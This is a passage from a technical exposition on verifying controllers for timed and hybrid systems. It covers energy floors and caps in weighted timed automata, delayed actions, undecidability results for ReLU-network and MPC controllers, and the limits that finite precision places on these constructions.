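For most safety limits, question 1 is enough. A battery holds a certain amount of energy and a motor overheats at a certain temperature, whether or not a better controller exists.

Choosing between two finished controllers does not require knowing the gap either. The robot that leaves immediately has a worst case of 21 units, and the trained one has a worst case of 14.5. Their gaps also differ by 6.5, because the unknown value is the same for both and cancels out.

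The value matters for claims about every possible controller. Suppose the weights measure minutes spent near people instead of energy. Checking a rule that allows at most three such minutes requires only the worst case of the robot in question. Checking a rule that keeps exposure within half a minute of the lowest achievable requires a bound on the gap between the two. A manufacturer's defence that no substantially safer controller exists also requires such a bound. Trials comparing the robot with other controllers cannot establish this, even if all the others perform worse, because the best controller may not be among those tested. The manufacturer needs a lower bound on the value, from a fixed opponent or from an algorithm for a restricted class of games.

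## Energy reserves and delayed actions as resource limits

The budgets considered so far limit the total energy a robot has used by the end of a play. A battery sets a limit at every moment, because a robot whose battery runs out on the way to its charger has failed, however much energy it would have gained there. Slow processors and motors impose a different limit by delaying the effect of decisions.

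### Floors and caps on stored energy

In an energy problem, a positive rate charges the battery and a negative rate drains it. There is no goal location, and the system should keep running forever. In 2008, Bouyer, Fahrenberg and colleagues, in *Infinite Runs in Weighted Timed Automata with Energy Constraints*, defined three problems, each with a known initial charge:

- **Lower-bound problem:** can the controller keep the energy level at 0 or above forever?
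- **Lower-weak-upper-bound problem:** can it do so if the store has a limited capacity and any surplus is lost?
- **Interval-bound problem:** can it keep the level between 0 and a cap forever, if going above the cap also counts as failure?

The lossy cap in the second problem models a battery whose charger switches off when it is full, and the hard cap in the third models a tank that must not overflow.

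An example from the paper, recast for a robot, shows how much the cap matters. Every hour the robot sorts parcels, then charges, then makes deliveries, and it may divide the hour among the three in any proportion. Sorting uses 3 units of energy an hour, charging adds 6 and delivering uses 6.

Suppose it starts with 1 unit and has a hard cap of 3. It can sort for 20 minutes, which empties the battery, then charge for 30 minutes and deliver for 10, ending with 2 units. Every hour after that, it can sort for 40 minutes and charge for 20, again ending with 2 units.

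With a hard cap of 2, a robot that starts with 1.5 units has at most 1 unit after an hour and 0 after two, and fails during the third. Its shortfall from 2 doubles every hour, so the only safe initial charge is exactly 2. An algorithm that repeatedly discards unsafe levels halves the remaining interval in each round but never reduces it to the single value 2. With a hard cap of 1, the robot cannot complete even one hour. With a lossy cap of 1, it can operate safely because it can stay on the charger with a full battery until the hour is over.

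This table gives the 2008 results for finite automata, which have no clocks, and for automata with one clock, with one entry updated:

| System | Floor only | Floor and lossy cap | Floor and hard cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite, no opponent | polynomial time | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| Finite, with opponent | NP ∩ coNP | NP ∩ coNP | EXPTIME-complete |
| One clock, no opponent | polynomial time | polynomial time | open in 2008 |
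| One clock, with opponent | open in 2008 | open in 2008 | undecidable |

A problem is in NP ∩ coNP if both yes and no answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. Here the proof is a strategy for one of the players that depends only on the current location. The updated entry is for finite automata with a hard cap and no opponent, a problem that Bouyer and colleagues had classified as NP-hard and in PSPACE. The 2013 paper on reachability with two clocks showed that this problem is PSPACE-complete, as Bouyer, Markey and colleagues note in *Average-energy games* (2017).

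Without an opponent or a cap, a finite automaton can run forever if it can reach a loop that loses no energy and complete one lap without its energy falling below 0. A hard cap makes the problem more difficult because the controller can also charge too much. Suppose the robot starts empty and has a hard cap of 11 units. It passes chargers that add 3, 5 and 8 units, may skip any of them, and then does a job that uses 11. It must arrive at the job with exactly 11 units, so it has to find a set of chargers that adds up to 11, here 3 and 8. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. With a lossy cap, the robot could use every charger.

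The polynomial-time results for one clock require transitions to leave the energy level unchanged. The algorithm decides whether every initial charge slightly above the given one is enough, which may not settle whether the given charge itself is enough.

*ω-Regular Energy Problems* (Dziadek, Fahrenberg and Schlehuber-Caissier, 2022) corrects part of the 2008 work by Bouyer and colleagues, who had claimed that a slight change to their algorithm for unlimited storage would handle a lossy cap. That algorithm looks for loops that raise the energy level, but no loop can raise the level of a full battery. The new algorithm handles the cap in polynomial time for finite automata, and also supports the added requirement that certain tasks recur forever.

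One example is a satellite that spends 35 minutes of each orbit in the Earth's shadow, using 10 units of energy a minute, and 55 minutes in the sun, gaining a net 40 units a minute. A battery that holds 350 units and starts full never runs out. The satellite must also transmit data from time to time, which takes five minutes. Timing both the shadow and the transmission would need a second clock. To avoid this, the model assumes that every transmission happens in the shadow and lengthens it. This assumption is unrealistic but pessimistic, so any schedule that works in the model also works in a more realistic one.

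### With a hard cap, one clock is enough for undecidability

The undecidable one-clock game is the interval-bound game. Its proof again translates a two-counter machine into a game, but it stores the counters c and d in the energy level:

5 − 1/(2^c · 3^d).

The hard cap is 5. Both counters start at 0, so the initial level is 4. Write e for the distance from the cap. For each instruction the controller has exactly one minute, which it should use as follows:

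1. Drain the battery at 6 units a minute until it is empty, which takes (5 − e)/6 minutes.
2. Charge at 30 units a minute until the level is 5, which takes 1/6 of a minute.
3. Drain at n units a minute for the remaining e/6 minutes.

The final level is 5 − n · e/6. With n = 3, the distance e halves, which adds 1 to c. With n = 2, e shrinks to a third of its value, which adds 1 to d. The rates 12 and 18 reverse these operations. To add 1 to c when c and d are both 0, the controller drains for 40 seconds, charges for 10, and drains at 3 units a minute for the last 10. The level is then 4.5, which encodes c = 1 and d = 0.

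The environment can check the first two steps. After the first, it can force the system to gain 5 units, which exceeds the cap unless the battery was empty. After the second, it can force a loss of 5 units, which takes the level below 0 unless the level was exactly 5. Similar checks detect false claims that a counter is zero. The controller can therefore stay within the limits forever if and only if the machine never halts.

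Guilmant and colleagues had to store the counters in a clock. In the interval-bound game, the floor and the cap make it possible to test the energy level itself, so the only clock needed is the one that measures the minute.

### Four clocks and no opponent

If the controller has no opponent and only the total cost counts, the optimum is computable with any number of clocks. Requiring the energy level to stay at 0 or above at every moment makes the problem harder. Bouyer, Larsen and Markey (2014), in *Lower-Bound Constrained Runs in Weighted Timed Automata*, first presented in 2012, prove that with four or more clocks no algorithm can decide whether some infinite run from a known initial charge meets this requirement. They describe the problem as "somewhat unexpectedly" undecidable.

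A lower bound of zero on the battery level can test whether two clocks are equal without an opponent. Suppose the battery is empty and the system has to raise the level by the reading of clock x, lower it by the reading of clock y, raise it by 2y and lower it by 2x. The level is x − y after the second change and y − x after the fourth. Neither may be negative, so the run can continue only if x = y. In a cost game, an opponent would have to choose between two routes to enforce this, but here a single run goes through both tests in sequence.

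The test relies on the battery being exactly empty. If it starts with 1 unit, the run can continue even when x and y differ by up to 1. This helps explain why the problem becomes decidable, in polynomial space, when the initial charge can be chosen freely. An algorithm can therefore determine whether some initial charge would keep a robot running forever, but no algorithm can determine in general whether 40 units would. The problem with a known charge also becomes decidable if it is restricted to runs of bounded duration.

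Two clocks are enough to make the problem undecidable, even without an opponent, when energy has both a floor and a hard cap, according to Bacci, Bouyer and colleagues (2018) in *Optimal and Robust Controller Synthesis Using Energy Timed Automata with Uncertainty*. Neither result settles the case of two or three clocks with only a floor.

These results concern the search for a controller. If the certifier already has a finished controller in the form of a timed automaton, Question 1 remains decidable for any number of clocks. The certifier can check the floor by computing the lowest energy level that any run can reach at any moment, which is a one-player minimum-cost problem, and can check a hard cap by computing the highest level in the same way. This doesn't cover controllers that respond to the energy level, such as one that charges until the level reaches 2, because a timed automaton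 cannot test that level.

### Uncertain energy rates

Real batteries and motors do not have exact rates. Bacci and colleagues treat the unknown rates as an opponent's choices, and show that an algorithm still exists for a large class of systems.

The running example is a one-minute loop in which the energy level must stay between 0 and 5. The system gains 2 units a minute for at least 15 seconds, then uses 3 units at once, and gains 4 units a minute for the rest of the minute. If the rates are exact, it can run forever from any level between 2 and 4. From 2, it waits 30 seconds, uses its last 3 units, and is back at 2 when the minute ends. From 1.9, it needs 33 seconds to reach 3 units, which leaves less time at the faster rate, so it ends the minute at 1.8 or lower.

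If each rate and each instantaneous change may be off by 0.1 in either direction, the safe range shrinks to between 2.435 and 3.635. At the lower end, the controller can wait at most 0.35 minutes before the instantaneous drop, because after a longer wait the level might end below where it began. The system is sure to gain only 0.665 units in that time, and the drop may be as large as 3.1, so the system needs to start with at least 3.1 − 0.665 = 2.435.

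The algorithms work on systems made of segments, where every clock resets at the end of each segment. If the rates are exact, no location between segments may lie on more than one loop. For each loop, the algorithm solves linear inequalities to find the energy levels from which the loop can run forever. From any other level, the loop can run only finitely many times, so the search ends.

With uncertain rates, loops may share locations, but each segment must take at least some minimum time. The energy level at the end of a segment is then uncertain by at least a fixed amount, 0.6 units in the example, so the algorithm needs to consider only a limited number of intervals at least that wide between the floor and the cap. Unlike the vanishing timing noise in the robust games, this uncertainty has a fixed minimum size, and the resets erase any information stored in the clocks.

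Bacci and colleagues applied the method to an industrial hydraulic system. A machine uses oil in a 20-second cycle, and its consumption varies by up to 0.1 litres a second. A pump that adds 2.2 litres a second must keep the reservoir between 4.9 and 25.1 litres, with the average level as low as possible. The controllers performed up to 22% better than those from an earlier method based on UPPAAL Tiga, which rounded time and oil levels and needed a separate check afterwards. Another earlier method learned when to switch the pump, with high penalties for leaving the safe range, but Bacci and colleagues point out that such penalties give no absolute guarantee.

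### Actions that take effect late

A neural network needs time to compute its output, and a heavy motor needs time to respond. If nothing relevant happens during the delay, the controller can compensate by deciding earlier. The warehouse robot should leave its dock at minute 4/3. If its network takes 0.2 minutes to run, the robot can start the computation 0.2 minutes before then, because the traffic's move comes only after the robot has left.

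Delay becomes a problem when the environment can act while a decision is pending. Larsen and Zimmermann study games in which the controller schedules actions that it cannot cancel and that take effect after a fixed delay. Games in which the controller instead perceives events late are equivalent to these, so the results also apply to a controller with slow sensors.

On their conveyor belt, where a box spends 8 to 10 seconds each at the drill, the paint station and the piston, the controller can now schedule the piston's kick only 13 or 22 seconds ahead. Counting from the box's arrival at the drill:

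- The box reaches the piston after 16 to 20 seconds.
- It leaves the piston after 24 to 30 seconds.

The box is certain to be in front of the piston between 20 and 24 seconds after it reaches the drill. If the controller schedules the kick at the drill with a 22-second delay, the kick lands in the middle of this window. The controller can also wait until the box reaches the paint station, when the safe window is 10 to 16 seconds away and the 13-second delay fits.

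If the box may spend anything from 6 to 10 seconds at each position, no strategy works. Counting from the drill, the box might arrive at the piston as late as second 20 or leave as early as second 18, so no moment is safe. Counting from the paint station, the safe window runs from second 10 to second 12, so even the shorter delay of 13 seconds is too long, though an 11-second delay would be short enough. A certifier therefore needs to know the longest time a network can take to respond, as well as what it will output.

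### Pending actions as memory

If the number of pending actions has no limit, no algorithm can decide whether the controller can reach its goal. Larsen and Zimmermann prove this for systems with one clock, one possible delay and no opponent. The same holds for the problem of avoiding bad locations forever.

The proof stores a two-counter machine's data in the list of pending actions. There are three actions, Z, O and #, each with a delay of one minute. The number of pending Zs is the value of the first counter, the number of pending Os is the value of the second, and # marks the end of the list. When an action takes effect, the controller normally reschedules it immediately, so the list cycles once a minute.

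Suppose the list is Z, Z, O, #, which represents the values 2 and 1. To add 1 to the first counter, the controller schedules an extra Z just before it schedules # again, which gives Z, Z, O, Z, #. To subtract 1, it lets one Z take effect without scheduling it again. If # takes effect before any Z has, the first counter is 0. The list can grow without limit because any number of actions fit into one minute if the gaps between them are short enough.

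If at most k actions can be pending, the problem becomes decidable. The algorithm turns the game into an ordinary timed game with k additional clocks, each measuring the time since the controller scheduled a particular pending action. The locations record which action each clock belongs to and how long that action's delay is. This makes the number of locations exponentially larger, and solving the resulting game takes exponential time, so the whole procedure takes doubly exponential time. UPPAAL Tiga can solve the translated games.

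Sometimes the limit k follows from the model. If every loop takes at least T seconds and schedules at most S actions, and no delay is longer than D seconds, at most

(⌈D/T⌉ + 1) · S

actions need to be pending at once. The conveyor belt's controller must wait at least 8 seconds between kicks, and its longest delay is 22 seconds, so the limit is (3 + 1) · 1 = 4.

Modelling a delayed action requires an additional clock, which matters once the game has weights. If a controller has one clock, an energy budget and a motor that responds late, allowing a single pending action turns its game into a two-clock weighted game, and no algorithm computes the value of every such game. This translation does not prove that delayed one-clock games are undecidable, but the one-clock algorithm does not cover them.

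### Which limits help

Analysis is easier when a system's memory is limited, either by a maximum number of pending actions or by a minimum segment length combined with uncertain rates. Limits on the energy level can make analysis harder, because a floor or a hard cap can be used to test whether a stored value is exactly right.

An engineer can often choose a resource limit that is easier to analyse. If the robot's charger switches off when the battery is full, the model should have a lossy cap, which discards excess energy. A hard cap would forbid harmless behaviour, and with one clock and an opponent it makes the general problem undecidable. Specifying a minimum time between commands also helps, because without one the number of pending commands has no limit. If a network produces a new command every 0.1 seconds and each takes effect 0.5 seconds later, at most six can be pending at once.

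## What changes when the controller is a neural network

The warehouse robot's trained controller is equivalent to a timed automaton, so an algorithm can compute its worst-case cost. If the weight of the controller's single neuron is changed from −1 to −9/10, no timed automaton can reproduce its output.

### A wait that no guard can express

In the two-clock game, Min has to wait (9/10)(1 − x) minutes to add 1 to the counter c. A ReLU neuron with weight −9/10 and bias 9/10 computes this wait for every reading of x between 0 and 1.

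A timed automaton acts when a clock satisfies a guard. If the guard is x = 2 and x reads a on arrival, the wait is 2 − a. If the automaton instead resets a clock on arrival and acts when that clock reaches 2, the wait is 2 for every a. An exact wait is always either a fixed number or a fixed number minus the reading of some clock, however many internal steps and extra clocks the automaton uses. As a function of a, the wait therefore has slope 0 or −1, while the neuron's output has slope −9/10. Measuring time in tenths of a minute made the robot's 1.3 a whole number, but it cannot remove this mismatch because changing units does not change the slope.

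This is consistent with the earlier finding that Min's honest strategies are timed automata. If Min plays honestly from the start of the game, it needs the waits for only a short list of readings, such as 0, 0.9 and 0.96, and a timed automaton can store that list. A timed automaton fails when it has to respond correctly to every reading, for instance because Max has lingered and changed x.

A designer can exclude such waits before training. In *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022) divide the state space into boxes and insert a layer in front of the network that replaces each state with the bounds of its box. The training algorithm leaves this layer unchanged and adjusts the rest as usual. The network therefore receives the same input for every state in a box and always gives the same output there. In the experiments,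 these networks earned rewards comparable to those of ordinary ones.

Applied to clocks, this method produces a timed automaton if the waits and the box edges are rational numbers. Guards identify the box on arrival, and one extra clock measures that box's fixed wait. The certifier can then compute the worst-case cost exactly. An ordinary ReLU network cannot be translated this way, and the problem of finding its worst-case cost can be undecidable.

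### A network that runs a program

Schilling and Zimmermann prove this for closed loops by building a network that carries out one instruction of a two-counter machine per round. Their proof doesn't need clocks, costs or an opponent.

They write the machine as a numbered list of lines. The small machine from the two-clock construction, which raises c to 1, lowers it again and halts, looks like this:

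| Line | Instruction |
|---|---|
| 0 | add 1 to c |
| 1 | if c is 0, go to line 4 |
| 2 | subtract 1 from c |
| 3 | if d is 0, go to line 1 |
| 4 | stop |

After each instruction, the machine continues with the next line unless it jumps. The counter d stays at 0, so line 3 always jumps back.

The network has three inputs, the line number p and the counters c and d, and three outputs, which are their next values. It contains one small sub-network, or gadget, for every line except the last. Each gadget needs a switch a that is 1 when p is the gadget's own line ℓ and 0 otherwise. For whole numbers p, ReLU neurons can compute it as

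a = max{1 − max{p − ℓ, 0} − max{ℓ − p, 0}, 0}.

The gadget for line 1 has to jump to line 4 if c is 0. The following formulas give it the behaviour that Schilling and Zimmermann require:

z = max{a − c, 0} and new p = p + a + 2z.

The number z is 1 only if the switch is on and c is 0. At line 1 with c = 0, the new line number is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. With c = 1, z is 0 and the machine moves to line 2. At any other line, a and z are both 0, so p stays the same. The arithmetic gadgets are simpler. To add 1 to c, a gadget adds a to both p and c. To subtract 1, it adds a to p and replaces c with max{c − a, 0}.

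All four gadgets work in parallel, and the three inactive ones return their inputs unchanged. The output layer adds the four results and subtracts the original inputs three times. If the state is (p, c, d) = (1, 0, 0), the gadgets return the line numbers 4, 1, 1 and 1, and the network outputs 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 3 = 4.

The plant does nothing except adopt the network's output as its new state. The closed loop therefore goes through the states

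(0, 0, 0) → (1, 1, 0) → (2, 1, 0) → (3, 0, 0) → (1, 0, 0) → (4, 0, 0).

Suppose every state with p = 4 is bad. The closed loop then reaches a bad state exactly when the machine halts. The same construction works for every two-counter machine, so no algorithm can decide for every network and plant whether the closed loop ever reaches a bad state.

The networks need only whole-number weights and six hidden layers for any program, although a longer program makes the layers wider. One hidden layer is enough if the network may have more inputs and outputs. To use just one, Schilling and Zimmermann place the six layers and the output layer side by side, so that each round of the loop computes one layer and passes the result on. Seven additional variables hold a 1 that moves one place per round and shows when an instruction is complete.

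The certifier here knows every weight and the exact starting state. It can easily predict any single round, but not the behaviour over unlimited time.

### What a search can still confirm

Simulation can detect violations from one known starting state. More often, a certifier must check a range of starting states, such as every battery charge between 30 and 40 units, and cannot simulate them one at a time.

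The search still works for many plants. A ReLU network maps a polyhedron of inputs to a finite union of polyhedra. If the plant does the same, a program can compute exactly which states the loop can reach after each round and check whether they overlap the bad set.

Schilling and Zimmermann extend this to any plant that can be described by a Büchi automaton, a finite automaton that reads infinite words. A real number written in binary is an infinite word. For any ReLU network, there is an automaton that reads the digits of the inputs and outputs in parallel and accepts exactly when the network would produce those outputs from those inputs. Chaining k copies of the network's and the plant's automata describes k rounds of the loop. A standard test on the chain then shows whether any state in the initial set can lead to a state in the bad set after k rounds. The method covers plants that switch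 between several linear rules, which is enough to model adaptive cruise control.

The program tries k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, so it eventually finds any violation but never confirms that there is none. No algorithm can do both for the whole class, because the class includes the plant that just copies the network's output.

### Two real numbers are enough

The counters in this construction can grow without limit, whereas a robot's battery charge and position stay within fixed bounds. Bounds alone do not make the problem decidable if the state can have unlimited precision, because the digits of a number between 0 and 1 can encode any amount of data. Decidability then depends on how many real numbers the state contains.

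When a ReLU network controls a piecewise affine plant, each step of the loop applies the same piecewise affine map. The reachability problem for such maps is to decide whether repeated application leads from a given point s to a given point t. Kannan and Lipton gave a polynomial-time algorithm for maps with a single piece, in any dimension. For maps with several pieces, Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon proved in 1994 that the problem is undecidable in dimension 2, but they left dimension 1 open (recounted in Ghahremani, Kelmendi and Ouaknine, 2023, *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps*).

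Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) show in *Iterated Narrow Networks* how a ReLU network can work with two numbers of this kind. They simulate a Turing machine, a program that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time. One number stores the tape to the left of the current cell, and the other stores the rest. Both numbers use base 4, with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. For example, the symbols 1, 0 become 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125.

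The leading symbol s of a stored number x is

s = max{4x − 2, 0} − max{4x − 3, 0}.

The leading symbol s is 0 when x lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and 1 when x lies between 3/4 and 1. To delete it, the network computes 4x − 1 − 2s. For x = 0.8125, s is 1 and the result is 3.25 − 3 = 0.25, the code for the remaining symbol 0. To write a new leading symbol, the network divides x by 4 and adds 1/4 for a 0 or 3/4 for a 1.

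Ordinary binary digits would not work. In binary, 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number, so two different tapes would share a code. The first digit also jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, and a ReLU network cannot reproduce a jump because its output is continuous. In the base-4 code, no valid number lies between 1/2 and 3/4, so the network's output can rise gradually across that gap.

A few extra digits at the front of the second number record the machine's internal state. Bournez and colleagues give a full proof of their earlier theorem that a ReLU network with two inputs, two outputs and at most three neurons in each hidden layer can carry out a step of any Turing machine encoded this way. A closed loop with two bounded state variables is therefore enough for undecidability.

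Verification tools usually check a whole box of starting states. Almost no point in a box is a valid code, and from an invalid point the loop might reach the bad set even though the machine never halts. No preliminary layer can turn all points into valid codes, because any continuous function from a box into the set of valid codes is constant. Bournez and colleagues instead add a variable that starts at 0 and becomes permanently positive once the network reads an invalid digit. The bad set then includes only states where this variable is still 0. The resulting network has four state variables and at most four neurons in each hidden layer.

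These constructions need a network that magnifies small differences. Each deletion multiplies a stored number by 4, so an error of ε grows to 4ᵏ · ε after k deletions. Bournez and colleagues expect that networks which never increase the distance between two states are easier to verify, but they have not proved it. Blanc (2026) recalls in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* that reachability is decidable for a related class, systems in which arbitrarily small disturbances never make additional points reachable.

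Particular structure can also make reachability decidable. A Bellman operator computes the best or worst chance of reaching a goal in a random process, and each new value is the largest or smallest of several weighted sums of the old ones. *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (Varonka and Watanabe, 2025) proves that, for Bellman operators whose values converge to a single point from every start, reachability is decidable in dimension 2, and in every dimension if the target is not that point.

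### Why one real number is hard

With one state variable and two pieces, the problem is equivalent to whether this loop ever stops: while x is not t, replace x with a₁x + b₁ if x is below a cutoff, and with a₂x + b₂ otherwise. Ghahremani and colleagues found an algorithm for maps that never send two different numbers to the same number. The general case was still open in late 2025, even with two pieces.

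A ReLU network with one input shows how such a simple loop can resist analysis:

f(x) = 2.5x − 7.5 · max{x − 4/15, 0} + 7.5 · max{x − 2/5, 0}.

The output rises from 0 to 2/3 as x goes from 0 to 4/15, falls back to 0 at x = 2/5, and rises again to 2/3 at x = 2/3. The loop therefore never leaves the interval from 0 to 2/3. Let the bad states be those strictly between 4/15 and 2/5, about 0.267 to 0.4.

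Starting from 0.2, the loop first visits 0.5, 0.25, 0.625, 0.5625, 0.40625 and 0.015625. It avoids the bad states for eleven rounds, then reaches one, at about 0.315, in the twelfth. Starting from 10/21, it is safe because it alternates between 4/21 and 10/21 forever. A certifier can recognise safety when the loop returns to an earlier state, but from some starting states the loop may be safe without ever doing so.

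The safe starting states are exactly the numbers that can be written in base 5/2 using only the digits 0 and 1. Each round gives one digit, which is 0 if x is at most 4/15 and 1 if x is at least 2/5. For example, 10/21 is 0.101010… in this base.

*The Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (Boker and Henzinger, 2025) studies the general form of this question. Given a discount factor λ, two weights and a target, the problem is to decide whether some infinite sequence of the two weights, with the i-th term multiplied by λⁱ, adds up to the target. The paper solves this for λ ≥ 1/2 and for λ = 1/n for any whole number n, and also shows how to decide whether an eventually repeating solution exists. The network above corresponds to λ = 2/5, which is not among the solved cases. The paper also proves that an algorithm for one-dimensional piecewise affine reachability would solve the problem for every λ.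 Because expansions in fractional bases are so poorly understood, this reduction alone makes a quick solution for dimension 1 unlikely.

### From state variables to clocks

A clock is much less flexible than the state variables in these proofs because it can only advance or return to zero. A controller cannot set it directly to a value such as 0.8125, so it is not obvious that undecidability carries over to a network that only chooses waiting times in a timed automaton. The argument below uses theorems from the papers discussed here but does not appear in any of them.

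Two clocks start at x = a and y = 0. The network waits f(a) minutes and the plant then resets x, so x reads 0 and y reads f(a). The network then waits f(f(a)) minutes and the plant resets y, which leaves x at f(f(a)). One clock stores the current number while the other measures the wait that will replace it. One of them always reads 0 when the network computes a wait, so x + y equals the stored number and the network can output f(x + y) every time.

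The loop therefore applies f repeatedly. If f is the network from the previous example and the plant measures time in fifteenths of a minute, the bad interval runs from 4 to 6 and ordinary guards can detect it. Deciding whether a ReLU policy keeps a two-clock plant out of a bad location is thus at least as hard as a one-variable problem that was still open in late 2025. This does not prove that the two-clock problem is undecidable. Every reset leaves one of the two clocks at 0, so this method can carry only one real number past a reset.

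Five clocks are enough to apply a map with two variables. Take the two-variable network that simulates a Turing machine, and call its outputs f(a, b) and g(a, b). Rescale the variables so that the first always lies between 1/2 and 1 and the second between 0 and 1/2. Clocks u and v hold the current values a and b, clock t measures a round of one minute, and clocks p and q receive the new values:

1. The network waits until 1 − f(a, b) minutes into the round, and the plant resets p.
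2. The network waits until 1 − g(a, b) minutes into the round, and the plant resets q.
3. When t = 1, the plant resets t, and the next round begins with the roles of u, v and p, q exchanged.

If f(a, b) is 0.8 and g(a, b) is 0.3, the plant resets p after 0.2 minutes and q after 0.7 minutes, so p reads 0.8 and q reads 0.3 at the end of the round. The rescaling ensures that p's reset never comes after q's. In the middle of a round, u and v have increased, but the network can recover their old values as u − t and v − t, so each wait remains a piecewise affine function of the clocks.

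Suppose the plant moves to the goal when the stored digits show that the machine has halted, and every cost is 0. The controller's worst-case cost is then 0 if the machine halts and +∞ if it does not. For any budget of 0 or more, an algorithm for question 1, whether this controller stays within its budget, would therefore solve the halting problem. If the halting location is a bad location instead of the goal, the same argument shows that safety is also undecidable.

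In this construction the program is in the network's weights, and the plant is almost the same for every program. Three clocks are enough if the plant's locations may contain the program. The plant always resets the clock that has run longest. If the last two waits were A and then B, the clocks read A + B, B and 0, so the network can compute both waits. These waits store two counters, c and d, as A = 1/2ᶜ and B = 1/2ᵈ. To add 1 to c, the network waits A/2 minutes and then B minutes, so the last two waits now store c + 1 and d.

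With c = 1 and d = 0, for example, the clocks read 1.5, 1 and 0. To add 1 to c, the network waits 0.25 minutes and then 1 minute. The clocks, from longest-running to most recent, then read 1.25, 1 and 0. The earlier stored wait has fallen from 1/2 to 1/4, so c is now 2. To subtract 1 from c, the network waits 2A minutes instead of A/2. To check whether c is 0, it waits A minutes, and a guard tests whether the middle clock, which now reads A, is exactly 1. A wait of B minutes then restores the original order. Operations on d work in the same way.

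The network in the three-clock version only has to halve, double or copy a stored number, depending on the location. Question 1 is decidable for controllers that are timed automata, with any number of clocks, so the difference comes entirely from waits that are proportional to a clock reading. The proof does not use the two-clock theorem, which concerns a search through all of Min's strategies, whereas here neither the controller nor the environment has any choices left.

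### Convergence, and controllers that nobody trained

Many controllers are meant to return a system to a resting point, such as a robot arm's holding position, rather than drive it to a goal location. The system is globally asymptotically stable if it converges to that point from every starting state and stays close whenever it starts close enough.

In *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*, Löfberg (2026) examines linear model-predictive control, a standard industrial method that involves no learning. The controller predicts the next few steps with a linear model, finds the commands that minimise a quadratic objective within given limits, applies the first command and repeats the calculation. The command is a continuous piecewise affine function of the state, as it would be if a ReLU network computed it.

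Löfberg proves in several ways that no algorithm can decide stability for all such controllers, even when they look only one step ahead. The simplest proof uses a plant whose next state is z = 2Ax + u, where x is the state, A a matrix and u the command. The controller minimises |u|² + |z|² and must keep every component of z between −1 and 1. Write v for Ax, so that u = z − 2v. The cost is then

|z − 2v|² + |z|² = 2|z − v|² + 2|v|².

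The controller cannot influence v, so it chooses the permitted z closest to v. A component of 0.4 in v stays 0.4 in z, while a component of 3 is cut to 1. The closed loop therefore multiplies the state by A and limits every component to the range from −1 to 1. Blondel, Bournez, Koiran and Tsitsiklis had already proved that stability is undecidable for systems of this form.

In these examples, the optimisation problem always has exactly one solution, and the controller never reaches a state where it cannot meet its limits. The number of state variables is not fixed, but another construction in the paper needs only three state variables and six command variables.

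Before proving this result, Löfberg notes that Korda had made the same observation for linear plants with ReLU controllers. A small network can perform the cut-off, since

max{v + 1, 0} − max{v − 1, 0} − 1

equals v between −1 and 1 and stays at the nearer limit outside that range. Replacing a trained network with a classical optimiser therefore does not by itself make the closed loop decidable. Both kinds of controller switch between affine rules, and that switching is what the proofs exploit.

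### Smooth activation functions

For a single decision by a ReLU network, an algorithm can always determine exactly whether some input in a given polyhedron leads to an output in another. This problem is NP-complete, so the algorithm may be slow. For networks with smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid eᶻ/(eᶻ + 1), nobody knows whether an exact algorithm exists even for a single decision.

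The difficulty goes back to a question Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s. An algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparison, logical connectives, "for all" and "there exists". Tarski's question was whether this remains true if statements may also contain the exponential function. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) still lists the question as open.

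*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that this problem is equivalent to verifying networks that may combine four activation functions: ReLU, the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) and ln(max{z, 0} + 1). An algorithm for either problem would yield one for the other.

An algorithm for Tarski's problem could also be used to answer questions about the networks, because the three smooth functions can all be defined with the exponential function. The converse requires networks to express multiplication, although their layers only add numbers and multiply them by fixed weights. For numbers of at least 1, u · v = w holds exactly when ln u + ln v = ln w, and a logarithmic neuron with input u − 1 outputs ln u. The same neuron expresses w = eᵘ as u = ln w.

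Verification only requires deciding whether an input with certain properties exists, while Tarski's statements can alternate between "for all" and "there exists". This difference doesn't matter, because every statement about the real numbers with the exponential function is equivalent to one that uses only "there exists".

Despite this equivalence, verification may still be decidable, since Tarski's question may have a positive answer. Special cases can also be easier. *Verisig* (2018) proves that exact reachability is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions about their weights, and notes that the problem becomes decidable for deeper networks if the certifier accepts a small tolerance in every constraint.

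## Finite precision in clocks and in networks

The undecidability proofs rely on exact real numbers or on counters that can grow without bound. A deployed controller has neither, because its timer advances in ticks and its processor stores each number in a fixed number of bits. If the plant model is discretised in the same way, the closed loop has finitely many states, and a program could in principle search them all. An engineer might conclude that undecidability arises only from the mathematical idealisation and can be ignored.

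### How many program steps fit into a clock

In the two-clock construction, Min stores the counters c and d and the step count n in the time left until x = 1, which is 1/(2^c · 3^d · 5^n). Even if both counters stay at 0, this time shrinks to a fifth of its previous value at every step. If the unit of time is one second and the timer ticks once a nanosecond, about four ticks are left after 12 steps, and after 13 steps less than one tick is left, which the timer cannot represent. A fraction with 53 binary digits, the precision of an ordinary 64-bit floating-point number, is enough for 22 steps.

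Counters above 0 use up the precision faster. If the program adds 1 to d at every step, the remaining time shrinks to a fifteenth of its previous value, so the nanosecond timer lasts seven steps and the 53-bit fraction lasts 13. Different counter values also become indistinguishable before the timer runs out. After 12 steps, c = 2 with d = 0 leaves 1.02 ticks and c = 0 with d = 1 leaves 1.37 ticks, both of which round to one tick.

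Slowing the game down barely helps. If the unit of time were a year instead of a second, the nanosecond timer would last for 23 steps instead of 12. A thousand steps would need more than 2,300 binary digits of precision.

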